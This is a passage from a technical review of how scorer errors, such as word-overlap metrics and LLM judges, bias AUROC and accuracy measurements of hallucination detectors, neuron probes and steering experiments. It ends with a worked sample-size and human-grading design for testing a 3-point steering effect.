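| 100 long correct answers labelled wrong | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 200 long correct answers labelled wrong | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Random errors pull AUROC towards 0.5 because they mix the two groups. If a share *u* of the answers labelled wrong are truly wrong, and a share *v* of those labelled correct are truly correct, then

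measured AUROC − 0.5 = (u + v − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

In the second row, *u* and *v* are both 0.9, so detector A's lead over chance shrinks from 0.30 to 0.24. Every detector's lead shrinks by the same factor, so the detectors' order stays the same on average.

Scoring errors linked to answer length can change which detector ranks higher. In the last row, 450 of the 700 answers labelled wrong are long, compared with 50 of the 300 labelled correct, so flagging long answers seems to work better than reading the model's knowledge. Any detector whose score rises with length benefits in the same way. If the scorer instead accepted too many long wrong answers, as InstructGPT did in the tests by Kamalloo and colleagues, detector B would fall below 0.5.

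In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved that any bias shared by a scorer and a detector distorts AUROC, and tested eight detectors with seven scorers on four models and four datasets. Answer length alone did about as well as real detectors when the labels came from word overlap, but ranked last when the labels came from LLM judges. Some detectors depend on length by construction, such as one that uses the probability of the whole answer, which falls with every extra token.

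In the same study, four people marked each of 450 answers, and the LLM judges agreed with them most closely. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend LLM judges for this purpose, but they warn that using the same language model as the judge and as part of the detector could create another shared bias.

Label errors can also damage a probe during training. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) found that errors that depended on the answer significantly hindered detection, unlike random errors. Their detectors tested faithfulness by looking for claims that a source text did not support. If the same scorer labels both the training and test data, a probe that has learned the scorer's mistakes gets credit for them.

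### Six detectors with two sets of labels

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures how much the choice of scorer matters for other researchers' detectors. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered 3,610 questions from NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions), 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. Two methods labelled the answers separately: ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score described earlier, with a cut-off of 0.3, and GPT-4o-mini, which was given the reference answer and marked each reply correct, incorrect or a refusal. Refusals counted as hallucinations.

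Three of the six detectors measure uncertainty. Perplexity reflects how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, length-normalised entropy applies a similar measure to several sampled answers and adjusts for length, and semantic entropy measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. The other three (Eigenscore, effective rank and LogDet) measure how varied the model's activations are. The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets, with ROUGE-L labels first and judge labels second. The prompts contained no example answers.

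| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 → 0.725 | 0.737 → 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 → 0.617 | 0.679 → 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.782 → 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.817 → 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 → 0.638 | 0.765 → 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 → 0.520 | 0.678 → 0.544 |
| Answer length alone | 0.790 → 0.643 | 0.908 → 0.644 |

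With judge labels, all six detectors looked worse on Mistral's answers. On Llama's answers, three looked worse and three looked slightly better, and the effective rank detector fell from first place to fourth.

Mistral's wordiness explains much of this. The prompt asked for answers "as briefly as possible", but Mistral often gave longer ones. On NQ-Open, ROUGE-L marked 7.8% of its answers correct and the judge marked 39.0% correct, so ROUGE-L rejected at least four fifths of the answers that the judge accepted. Adding five short sample answers to the prompt brought the two figures closer, to 20.9% and 35.8%. The gaps in AUROC mostly narrowed too. For Eigenscore on Mistral, the average was 0.760 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.694 with judge labels.

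The paper's headline result is a drop of "up to 45.9%", for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The loss of 0.268 is 45.9% of the lower figure but about 31% of the higher one, which is the usual base for a drop. Another table in the paper uses the higher figure, so a single fall in effective rank's score on Llama appears as 20.2% in one place and 16.7% in another. Both calculations ignore that guessing scores 0.5. Perplexity's lead over guessing fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

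Many of the paper's AUROCs are close to 0.5, but none is below it. The researchers may therefore have chosen for each result whether a high or a low score counted as suspicious. If so, the lowest AUROCs overstate how well the detectors work, because someone using a detector in practice has to make that choice beforehand.

### Answer length as a detector

With ROUGE-L labels, answer length had a higher average AUROC than any of the six detectors on both models. With judge labels, its average AUROC fell to about 0.64, still higher than three detectors on Llama and four on Mistral. Wrong answers did tend to be longer, so length helps identify them, but only modestly. When the prompt included example answers, the average length of ten sampled replies had an AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral, second only to semantic entropy at 0.732.

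Much of the success of two of the activation-based detectors may come from tracking answer length. Eigenscore correlated with length at 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, and effective rank at 0.76 and 0.80. Semantic entropy, whose performance dropped least when the labels changed, had lower correlations of 0.44 and 0.63.

The researchers also lengthened Mistral's answers by repeating their sentences, without adding new claims. With four repetitions, AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-Open and from 0.843 to 0.919 on TriviaQA. The results table omits the detector's name, but both starting values match those for perplexity with ROUGE-L labels. A researcher could make a detector look better by making the answers more repetitive.

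The judge labels may also be somewhat biased by length. GPT-3.5 rejected many long correct answers in the EVOUNA tests described earlier, and *The Illusion of Progress* does not report whether GPT-4o-mini's errors depended on length. If GPT-4o-mini also rejected long correct answers too often, the true AUROC of length would be lower than 0.64.

### The 200 answers that people marked

Three volunteers marked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, and their kappa was 0.80. Against their consensus, kappa was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The published rates fit the following counts:

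| | 70 answers people marked wrong | 130 answers people marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L marked wrong | 67 | 100 |
| Judge marked wrong | 67 | 24 |

Both scorers had a specificity of 0.96, but ROUGE-L's sensitivity was 0.23 and the judge's was 0.82. ROUGE-L rejected nearly all the wrong answers because it rejected most answers, right or wrong.

The paper contradicts itself about how well ROUGE detects hallucinations. The abstract says ROUGE has high recall and "extremely low precision". The counts support this, since ROUGE flagged 67 of the 70 wrong answers but only 67 of its 167 flags were right. A later section says ROUGE has high precision and misses many hallucinations, but it missed only three, the same number as the judge. The confusion may come from ROUGE's high precision at finding correct answers, as 30 of the 33 answers it accepted were correct.

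The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge conflicted, so these figures do not describe ordinary answers. The counts imply at least 76 conflicts among the 200 answers. One of the scorers must be wrong in each conflict, so including more conflicts lowers the measured agreement of at least one scorer. The sample can show how ROUGE-L fails, but measuring how often either scorer fails would require a random sample.

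The fixed cut-off probably caused much of the problem. When the researchers used the raw ROUGE-L score to separate answers the judge accepted from those it rejected, its AUROC was 0.88 on Llama and 0.83 on Mistral. It outperformed four alternatives, including BERTScore, which compares meanings through embeddings. Santilli and colleagues also found that agreement with people depended heavily on the cut-off, and that the best cut-off varied between tasks. The paper did not test contains matching, which does not penalise extra words.

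### Neurons linked to hallucination

Interpretability researchers use similar labels to find out where a model represents the truth of its answers. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons whose activity predicts hallucination. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, leaving out those it declined to answer. They then trained a probe that had to rely on very few neurons.

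The probe used fewer than 0.1% of each model's neurons. On single answers from Gemma 3 4B to TriviaQA questions, it was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 62.0% for a probe on the same number of random neurons. Amplifying the probe's selected neurons generally made models more compliant, for instance more willing to accept a false premise.

GPT-4o located the words that stated each answer, but the description of the method does not name the scorer that decided whether an answer was correct. (The printed formula for the labels also contradicts the text by giving the value 1 to truthful answers, presumably by mistake.)

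Requiring ten identical verdicts protects well against random scoring errors. A scorer that gets a random 5% of verdicts wrong will almost never reject the same correct answer ten times. Its errors will instead cause the researchers to discard about 40% of the questions that the model always gets right.

The rule does not remove scoring errors that recur. If a reference list omits a valid name, ten correct answers that use this name all count as hallucinations. Suppose the model always gets 1,000 questions right and 500 wrong, and the reference lists omit its wording for 5% of the questions it gets right. Then 50 of the 550 answers labeled as hallucinations are correct, and the probe may select neurons that respond to unusual wording.

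In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using contains matching as the scorer. On Gemma 3 4B, the probe's AUROC was 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on the biomedical set BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open. They describe detection on TriviaQA and BioASQ as stronger than in the original study, but they compare how far their AUROC exceeds 0.5 with the original's gain in accuracy over random neurons, which is a different measure.

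The probe's selection of neurons was less reliable than its detection. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the probe on resampled data, two selections shared an average of only 45% to 69% of the neurons that appeared in at least one of them, depending on the dataset. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the probe had left out. Correcting the labels would not fix this, because a probe can often replace one of these neurons with another that carries nearly the same information.

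Their scorer also counted refusals as wrong, while the original study left them out of the training data. The new probe may therefore partly detect refusals. The same rule makes their intervention hard to interpret. Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 48.2%. If the selected neurons make a model too compliant, switching them off could make it refuse more often, which would lower its measured accuracy.

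Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained such probes in six fields, including law, finance and science. Average AUROC fell from 0.783 in the field a probe was trained on to 0.563 in a different one. They conclude that each field has its own hallucination neurons. Scoring errors could contribute to the fall if they vary by field, because learning the errors in one field would not improve a probe's AUROC in another.

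### Probes on the words of the answer

Research on H-neurons built partly on *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), which found that probes work best on a model's activations at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.85 at those tokens and 0.71 at the last token of the reply. For Llama 3 8B the gain was much smaller, from 0.81 to 0.83.

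Orgad and colleagues mainly used a stricter version of contains matching, which accepted a reply if the reference answer appeared before any wrong alternative. A manual check showed that this was accurate in almost all cases. The exception was Natural Questions with supporting documents, where it rejected correct answers, so they used an LLM judge for that dataset.

If the remaining errors were random, the true AUROCs would be slightly higher than the published ones. But the method of finding the answer tokens also depended on the labels. When the reply contained the reference answer, a program located it by string search. Otherwise, a language model picked out the answer. If the search tended to select short answers such as "Hartford" and the language model tended to select longer phrases, the probe could learn to recognise which method had chosen the tokens. The researchers excluded replies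 from which they could not extract a valid answer. This does not remove the difference between the two methods, but using the same method for every reply would.

They also concluded that a model may encode the correct answer yet consistently write a wrong one. A scorer that misses valid wordings could make this seem more common than it is. Suppose a model usually writes "the FBI" and occasionally "Federal Bureau of Investigation", and the reference list has only the full name. A probe trained on these labels could learn to prefer full names. Choosing the answer the probe rates highest would then raise the measured accuracy, even though both wordings are correct. People could check for this by marking the answers the model usually gives but the scorer rejects.

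### Forecasts that a judge matches to outcomes

The July 2026 forecasting study by Sarfati and colleagues used an LLM judge's verdicts as labels for both training and testing the probe. In the main test, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting made ten forecasts for each of 302 questions. The probe and the model's stated confidence separated correct from incorrect forecasts about equally well, each with an AUROC of about 0.76.

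The probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence.

Label errors could favour the probe over the model's stated confidence. Suppose the judge rejects 10% of correct forecasts and accepts no wrong ones. Of the forecasts that have an 80% chance of being right, it will mark only 72% as correct. A probe trained on these labels learns to predict 72%, and it seems perfectly calibrated when the same judge labels the test data. A model that correctly states 80% confidence seems overconfident by 8 points.

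This is unlikely to explain the whole difference. When the model stated 93% confidence, the judge marked only 70% of its forecasts correct. If the model were perfectly calibrated, the judge would have to reject about a quarter of correct forecasts to produce that gap. When the model stated 75% confidence, the judge marked only 44% correct, which would require it to reject about 40% of correct forecasts.

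A separate experiment on competition mathematics also suggests that such probes measure more than the judge's scoring tendencies. The answers are numbers, so there is little room for disagreement about wording. On 580 solutions from Qwen3-8B, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.894, versus 0.752 for the best alternative, a confidence measure based on the model's token probabilities. Calibration error was 0.083 for the probe and 0.270 for the best alternative.

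### Testing for length

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) uses numbers and multiple-choice letters as its test answers because exact answers remove most length-related scoring errors. However, the scorer can still mark a reply wrong because it cannot find a valid option in it. If this happens more often in long replies, the labels again depend on length.

For free-text answers, researchers can compare answers of similar length. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes this comparison on a dataset whose answers vary widely in length. For one model, the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest. But within each fifth, token count predicted hallucination barely better than chance, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57. A detector that still works within such groups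 must be using something besides length.

*The First Token Knows* (2026) instead measures the correlation between a detector's score and answer length after statistically removing the effect of correctness. For Llama, this adjustment shrank the correlation from −0.16 to −0.02 on the question set PopQA, but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on TriviaQA. The method assumes the correctness labels are accurate. If a scorer rejects answers for being long, removing the effect of its labels also removes part of the effect of length, so the detector looks less dependent on length than it is.

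### When people recheck the labels

When a detector and a label disagree, the label may be wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) examined such conflicts in two sets of news summaries labelled for faithfulness to the source article. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for claims that the article did not support. Two of the researchers then settled cases where the models and the original human label did not all agree. They reviewed all 41 such cases among the 235 summaries in QAGS-C, and the first 100 of 242 among the 1,600 in SummEval.

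The reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of the 21 QAGS-C cases and 55 of the 63 SummEval cases where both models disagreed with the original label. With the revised labels, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 86.0% to 90.2%, and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%.

The procedure favoured the models. The reviewers saw each model's verdict and reasons before deciding, so a persuasive but wrong explanation could have influenced them. They did not simply defer to the models, since they sided with GPT-5 Mini in only 1 of the 12 QAGS-C cases where it alone disagreed. However, if the reviewers could not agree after discussion, the decision went to a majority vote, in which the models had two of the five votes.

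They also left untouched every case in which both models agreed with the original label, so any mistake shared by all three would have been missed. Changing labels only where a model disagrees can correct errors that lowered the models' measured accuracy, but not errors that raised it. On SummEval the revised accuracies are partly extrapolated, because the reviewers did not examine the other 142 conflicts.

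Researchers who train probes could make this procedure fairer by having people recheck two random samples of answers, one where the probe and the label agree and one where they disagree, without seeing either verdict. Weighting the samples by how common each case is would give an estimate of the scorer's error rate across all the answers. Rechecking would also show whether the probe's apparent mistakes are labeling errors.

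## Combining scorers: a worked experiment

Keyword scorers and LLM judges tend to make different mistakes, so using more than one scorer might catch some of those mistakes. Researchers have combined scorers in three main ways: several judges vote, a third judge settles disagreements between two others, or a judge grades only the answers that a keyword scorer rejects.

### Panels of judges

In 2024, *Replacing Judges with Juries* compared GPT-4 with a panel that took the majority vote of three smaller models from different companies. The table shows each scorer's kappa with human graders on three question sets. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

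| Scorer | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains matching | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Command R | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Panel of the last three | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 and agreed better with people. But most of its advantage in agreement came from GPT-4 being a poor judge here. Telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.63 to 0.73. Haiku alone was nearly as good as the panel, and it was cheaper because the panel runs Haiku plus other models.

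The gap between the panel's scores and human scores was also more consistent across answering models. On questions that needed several searches, the gap had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5's scores. This consistency matters more for comparing models than a small gain in kappa does.

*CLEV* (Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad, 2025) reduces the number of judge calls by using two judges and consulting a third only when they disagree. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025), which introduced the method under that name, tested it on 7,500 answers from five models. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B marked every answer, and GPT-3.5 settled the 1,318 disagreements, for an average of about 2.2 calls per answer instead of three.

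The paper gives kappas for 16 pairs of model and dataset. Over these pairs, the average kappa with people was 0.90 for the three judges together, 0.83 for Llama alone and 0.48 for contains matching. The three judges together had a higher kappa than any single judge in all 16 pairs.

The method should give the same verdicts as a majority vote of the same three judges, because a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. Yet in one case the paper reports a kappa of 0.76 for its method and 0.90 for the majority vote, so the verdicts or the calculations must have differed between the two tests.

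If the first two judges make the same mistake, the third is not consulted. Such shared mistakes are a risk on questions about recent events. One judge accepted January 1, 2023 as the date of the latest game between two American football teams, and its output wrongly stated that this matched the reference answer of November 24, 2024.

### Keyword matching first, then a judge

Keyword scorers reject many correct answers but usually accept few wrong ones. In Badshah and Sajjad's tests, "contains" matching wrongly accepted only 11 of the 7,500 answers. A researcher can therefore accept the keyword matches and send the rest to a judge.

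Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, tried combining exact match with a language-model judge on answers to 1,000 HotpotQA questions. The verdicts from exact match alone had an F1 of 0.82, those from a large Qwen3 judge alone had 0.80, and those from the two together had 0.95. The combination differs from the judge alone only when exact match accepts an answer that the judge rejects, so the judge must have rejected many exact matches. The labels came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and may favour judges that make similar mistakes.

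The gain was smaller in mathematics. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that rule-based scorers had a sensitivity of about 86%, and that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. Using a small model to recheck the rejected answers raised sensitivity by about 3 points.

The number of judge calls this saves depends on how many answers the keyword scorer accepts. In Badshah and Sajjad's tests, contains matching accepted between 16% and 77% of answers, depending on the model and dataset. In *StudyBench* (2026), which uses stricter rules on harder problems, the rules accepted only 11% of 6,720 answers, so the judge had to mark the other 89%, of which it accepted 29%.

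Keyword-first scoring is riskier in a steering experiment. If steering makes the model deny the right answer or list several candidates, contains matching accepts those replies and they never go to the judge. The 11 wrong acceptances came from ordinary answers, so they are weak evidence of how many to expect among steered ones.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A vote corrects errors only if the judges make them on different answers. Kohli tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (May 2026) with nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the design effect described earlier, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number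 with that correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On three other datasets the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although identifying that member required the correct labels. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Using models from different companies did not make the judges independent, since the two models in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different families.

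People disagreed on many of Kohli's items, so some of these errors are matters of opinion. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested small judges on a task closer to factual scoring, comparing solutions with a reference answer. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. The best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time but needed three times as many calls. The difference in accuracy is well within sampling error.

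*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found no panel that was clearly better than the best single judge. On 82 of 83 items where a cheaper judge was confident and wrong, the median verdict of three LLM judges was the same wrong verdict.

One likely cause is that different models get the same facts wrong. When models gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Those models were answering questions rather than grading answers, but a judge that relies on its own knowledge could make the same mistakes.

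CLEV's large gain may reflect its older judges, which erred in different ways. Mistral 7B sometimes ignored the reference, while GPT-3.5 was often too strict about wording. With current judges, a second LLM may add little. A keyword scorer is much less accurate than an LLM judge, but its errors have different causes, so a disagreement between the two is a useful sign that someone should read the answer.

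### Planning a test of a 3-point effect

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a steering direction raises factual accuracy by 3 points. The design below applies the formulas from earlier sections to invented error rates. It is not a published protocol.

The researcher starts with a pilot of 200 questions, which the model answers with and without steering. The researcher uses the pilot to choose the layer and steering strength, and leaves its questions out of the main experiment. People grade all the pilot answers, because an automated scorer's errors would inflate the number of discordant pairs.

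If steering changes the correctness of 20 answers, the discordant share is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 15%. With perfect scoring, detecting a 3-point change with 80% power takes about 870 questions if the discordant share is 10% and 1,300 if it is 15%. Scoring errors increase the number needed, so the researcher chooses 1,500.

Each question should have one specific answer. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that models encode but do not state, used questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels for this reason. It avoided birthplaces, because a city and a country can both be right. The set should also include questions that the unsteered model answers correctly, or the experiment cannot detect whether steering makes correct answers wrong.

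The model then answers all 1,500 questions in both conditions, and a contains matcher and an LLM judge each mark all 3,000 answers. At this size, saving judge calls is not worth the risk of relying on the matcher alone. The researcher chooses the judge's verdict as the main score before seeing any results.

The researcher shuffles the answers and sends each one to the judge separately, with only the question and the reference answer, to hide which condition produced it. If the two conditions give identical text, the judge marks it once. The style of each answer is still visible, so a judge biased against hedging will still penalise hedged answers.

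The pilot can also show whether the judge should explain its verdicts. When Badshah and Sajjad stopped asking GPT-3.5 for explanations, its agreement with human raters fell from a kappa of 0.95 to 0.72. Laddha and colleagues found that most judges did better on mathematics when they gave one-word verdicts, but most did worse on general questions.

### Why an ordinary audit is too weak

Many researchers check a judge by marking a small random sample of answers. In *Beyond Scalars* (2026), for example, people checked 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with more than 95% of them. If they had agreed with exactly 95, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate would run from 89% to 98%.

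A larger audit of both conditions still falls short. Suppose people mark 200 random answers from each condition, and about 80 of each 200 are wrong. If the judge rejects 72 of the 80, its specificity is 0.90, with a standard error of

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 80) = 3.4 percentage points

The standard error of the difference between two such estimates is 4.7 points, so its 95% interval is about ±9.3 points. Wrong answers make up about 40% of the total, so a specificity difference of 9.3 points would create a false effect of 3.7 points. If sensitivity is 0.98 in both conditions, uncertainty about it widens the range of possible false effects to about ±4.3 points.

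The researcher might find a specificity of 0.90 without steering and 0.85 with it, note that the difference is not significant, and conclude that the judge is fair. If that difference is real, it adds 2 points to the measured effect.

### Grading the pairs that changed

The researcher can use a similar amount of labour better by choosing which answers people read. Suppose steering truly fixes 98 answers and breaks 53, a gain of 45 answers or 3 points. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.90 in both conditions. Where steering has no effect on correctness, it leaves the text identical in 30% of pairs. The expected counts are then roughly:

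| Judge's verdict | Pairs | Truly fixed | Truly broken | No true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 220 | 87 | 47 | 86 |
| Stayed the same | 1,280 | 11 | 6 | 1,263 |
| Total | 1,500 | 98 | 53 | 1,349 |

People grade both answers in all 220 changed pairs. This takes 440 gradings, compared with 400 for the ordinary audit, and removes all 86 false changes. The only changes still undetected are the 17 that the judge missed.

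This step also removes most of the bias from unequal scorer error. In the earlier example, steering had no true effect on overall accuracy. If it fixed 5% of answers and broke another 5%, grading the pairs that each scorer marked as changed would shrink the judge's false gain from 2.4 points to about 0.3, and the keyword scorer's false loss from 6.0 points to about 0.5. The remaining bias comes from true changes that a scorer misses, and only 10% of pairs contain a true change.

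To estimate what the judge overlooked, people also grade a random sample of 200 of the 1,280 unchanged pairs. Each sampled pair stands for 6.4 pairs, so the estimate is

[(fixed − broken among the 220) + 6.4 × (fixed − broken in the sample)] / 1,500

If the sample contains two fixed answers and one broken one, the result is (40 + 6.4) / 1,500, or 3.1 points. On average, this formula gives the same result as having people grade all 3,000 answers, whatever the judge's error rates. The judge affects only the precision, by determining which pairs people read.

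The table compares three ways to use human grades for 420 pairs. The half-widths include the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

| Use of the 420 graded pairs | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Random pairs, human grades alone | 3.0 points |
| Random pairs, combined with the judge through PPI++ | 2.4 points |
| All 220 changed pairs and 200 of the rest | 2.0 points |

The last method has about 83% power to detect a true effect of 3 points. Its weakness is that it is expected to find only two or three overlooked changes in the sample, and each one moves the estimate by 0.4 points.

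The keyword scorer can help choose which pairs people grade. Suppose its verdict changed on another 100 pairs where the judge's did not, and these include 13 of the 17 changes the judge missed. People could grade all 100 and a random 100 of the remaining 1,180. With the same labour, the half-width falls to 1.8 points and the power rises to about 90%. This works only if the keyword scorer detects changes that the judge misses, so a second judge with the same weaknesses would be less useful.

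### The bias that remains

The graders should see one answer at a time, in random order, without being told the condition or the scorers' verdicts. The changed pairs should be mixed with the others, because graders who knew that a pair had changed might expect one answer to be right and the other wrong.

Graders can still recognise a steered answer by its style, which may sway their judgement. If the share of wrong answers they accept is 3 percentage points higher when the model is steered, the estimated effect rises by about 1.1 points. Grading more answers would not reduce this bias. Having graders look up the facts would help, as would asking them to grade only the part of the reply that answers the question.

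Looking up the facts also protects against incomplete reference answers, which create a false change if steering makes the model prefer another valid name.

Even when the answers are graded well, a gain in accuracy shows only that steering helped on questions like these. The experiment still needs the random-direction control described earlier, graded in the same way.

### What to report

A reader can check most of this from a few items:

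- the judge's exact version and full prompt, the keyword rule, and which of the two was the main score;
- for each scorer, the number of questions answered correctly in both conditions, only without steering, only with it, and in neither;
- the human grades for the changed pairs and for the sample of the rest, with the size of each group and the agreement between graders;
- the number of declined and incoherent answers in each condition;
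- the estimated difference with its confidence interval, and how many layers and strengths the researcher tried before choosing one;
- all the answers and verdicts, so that others can score them again.
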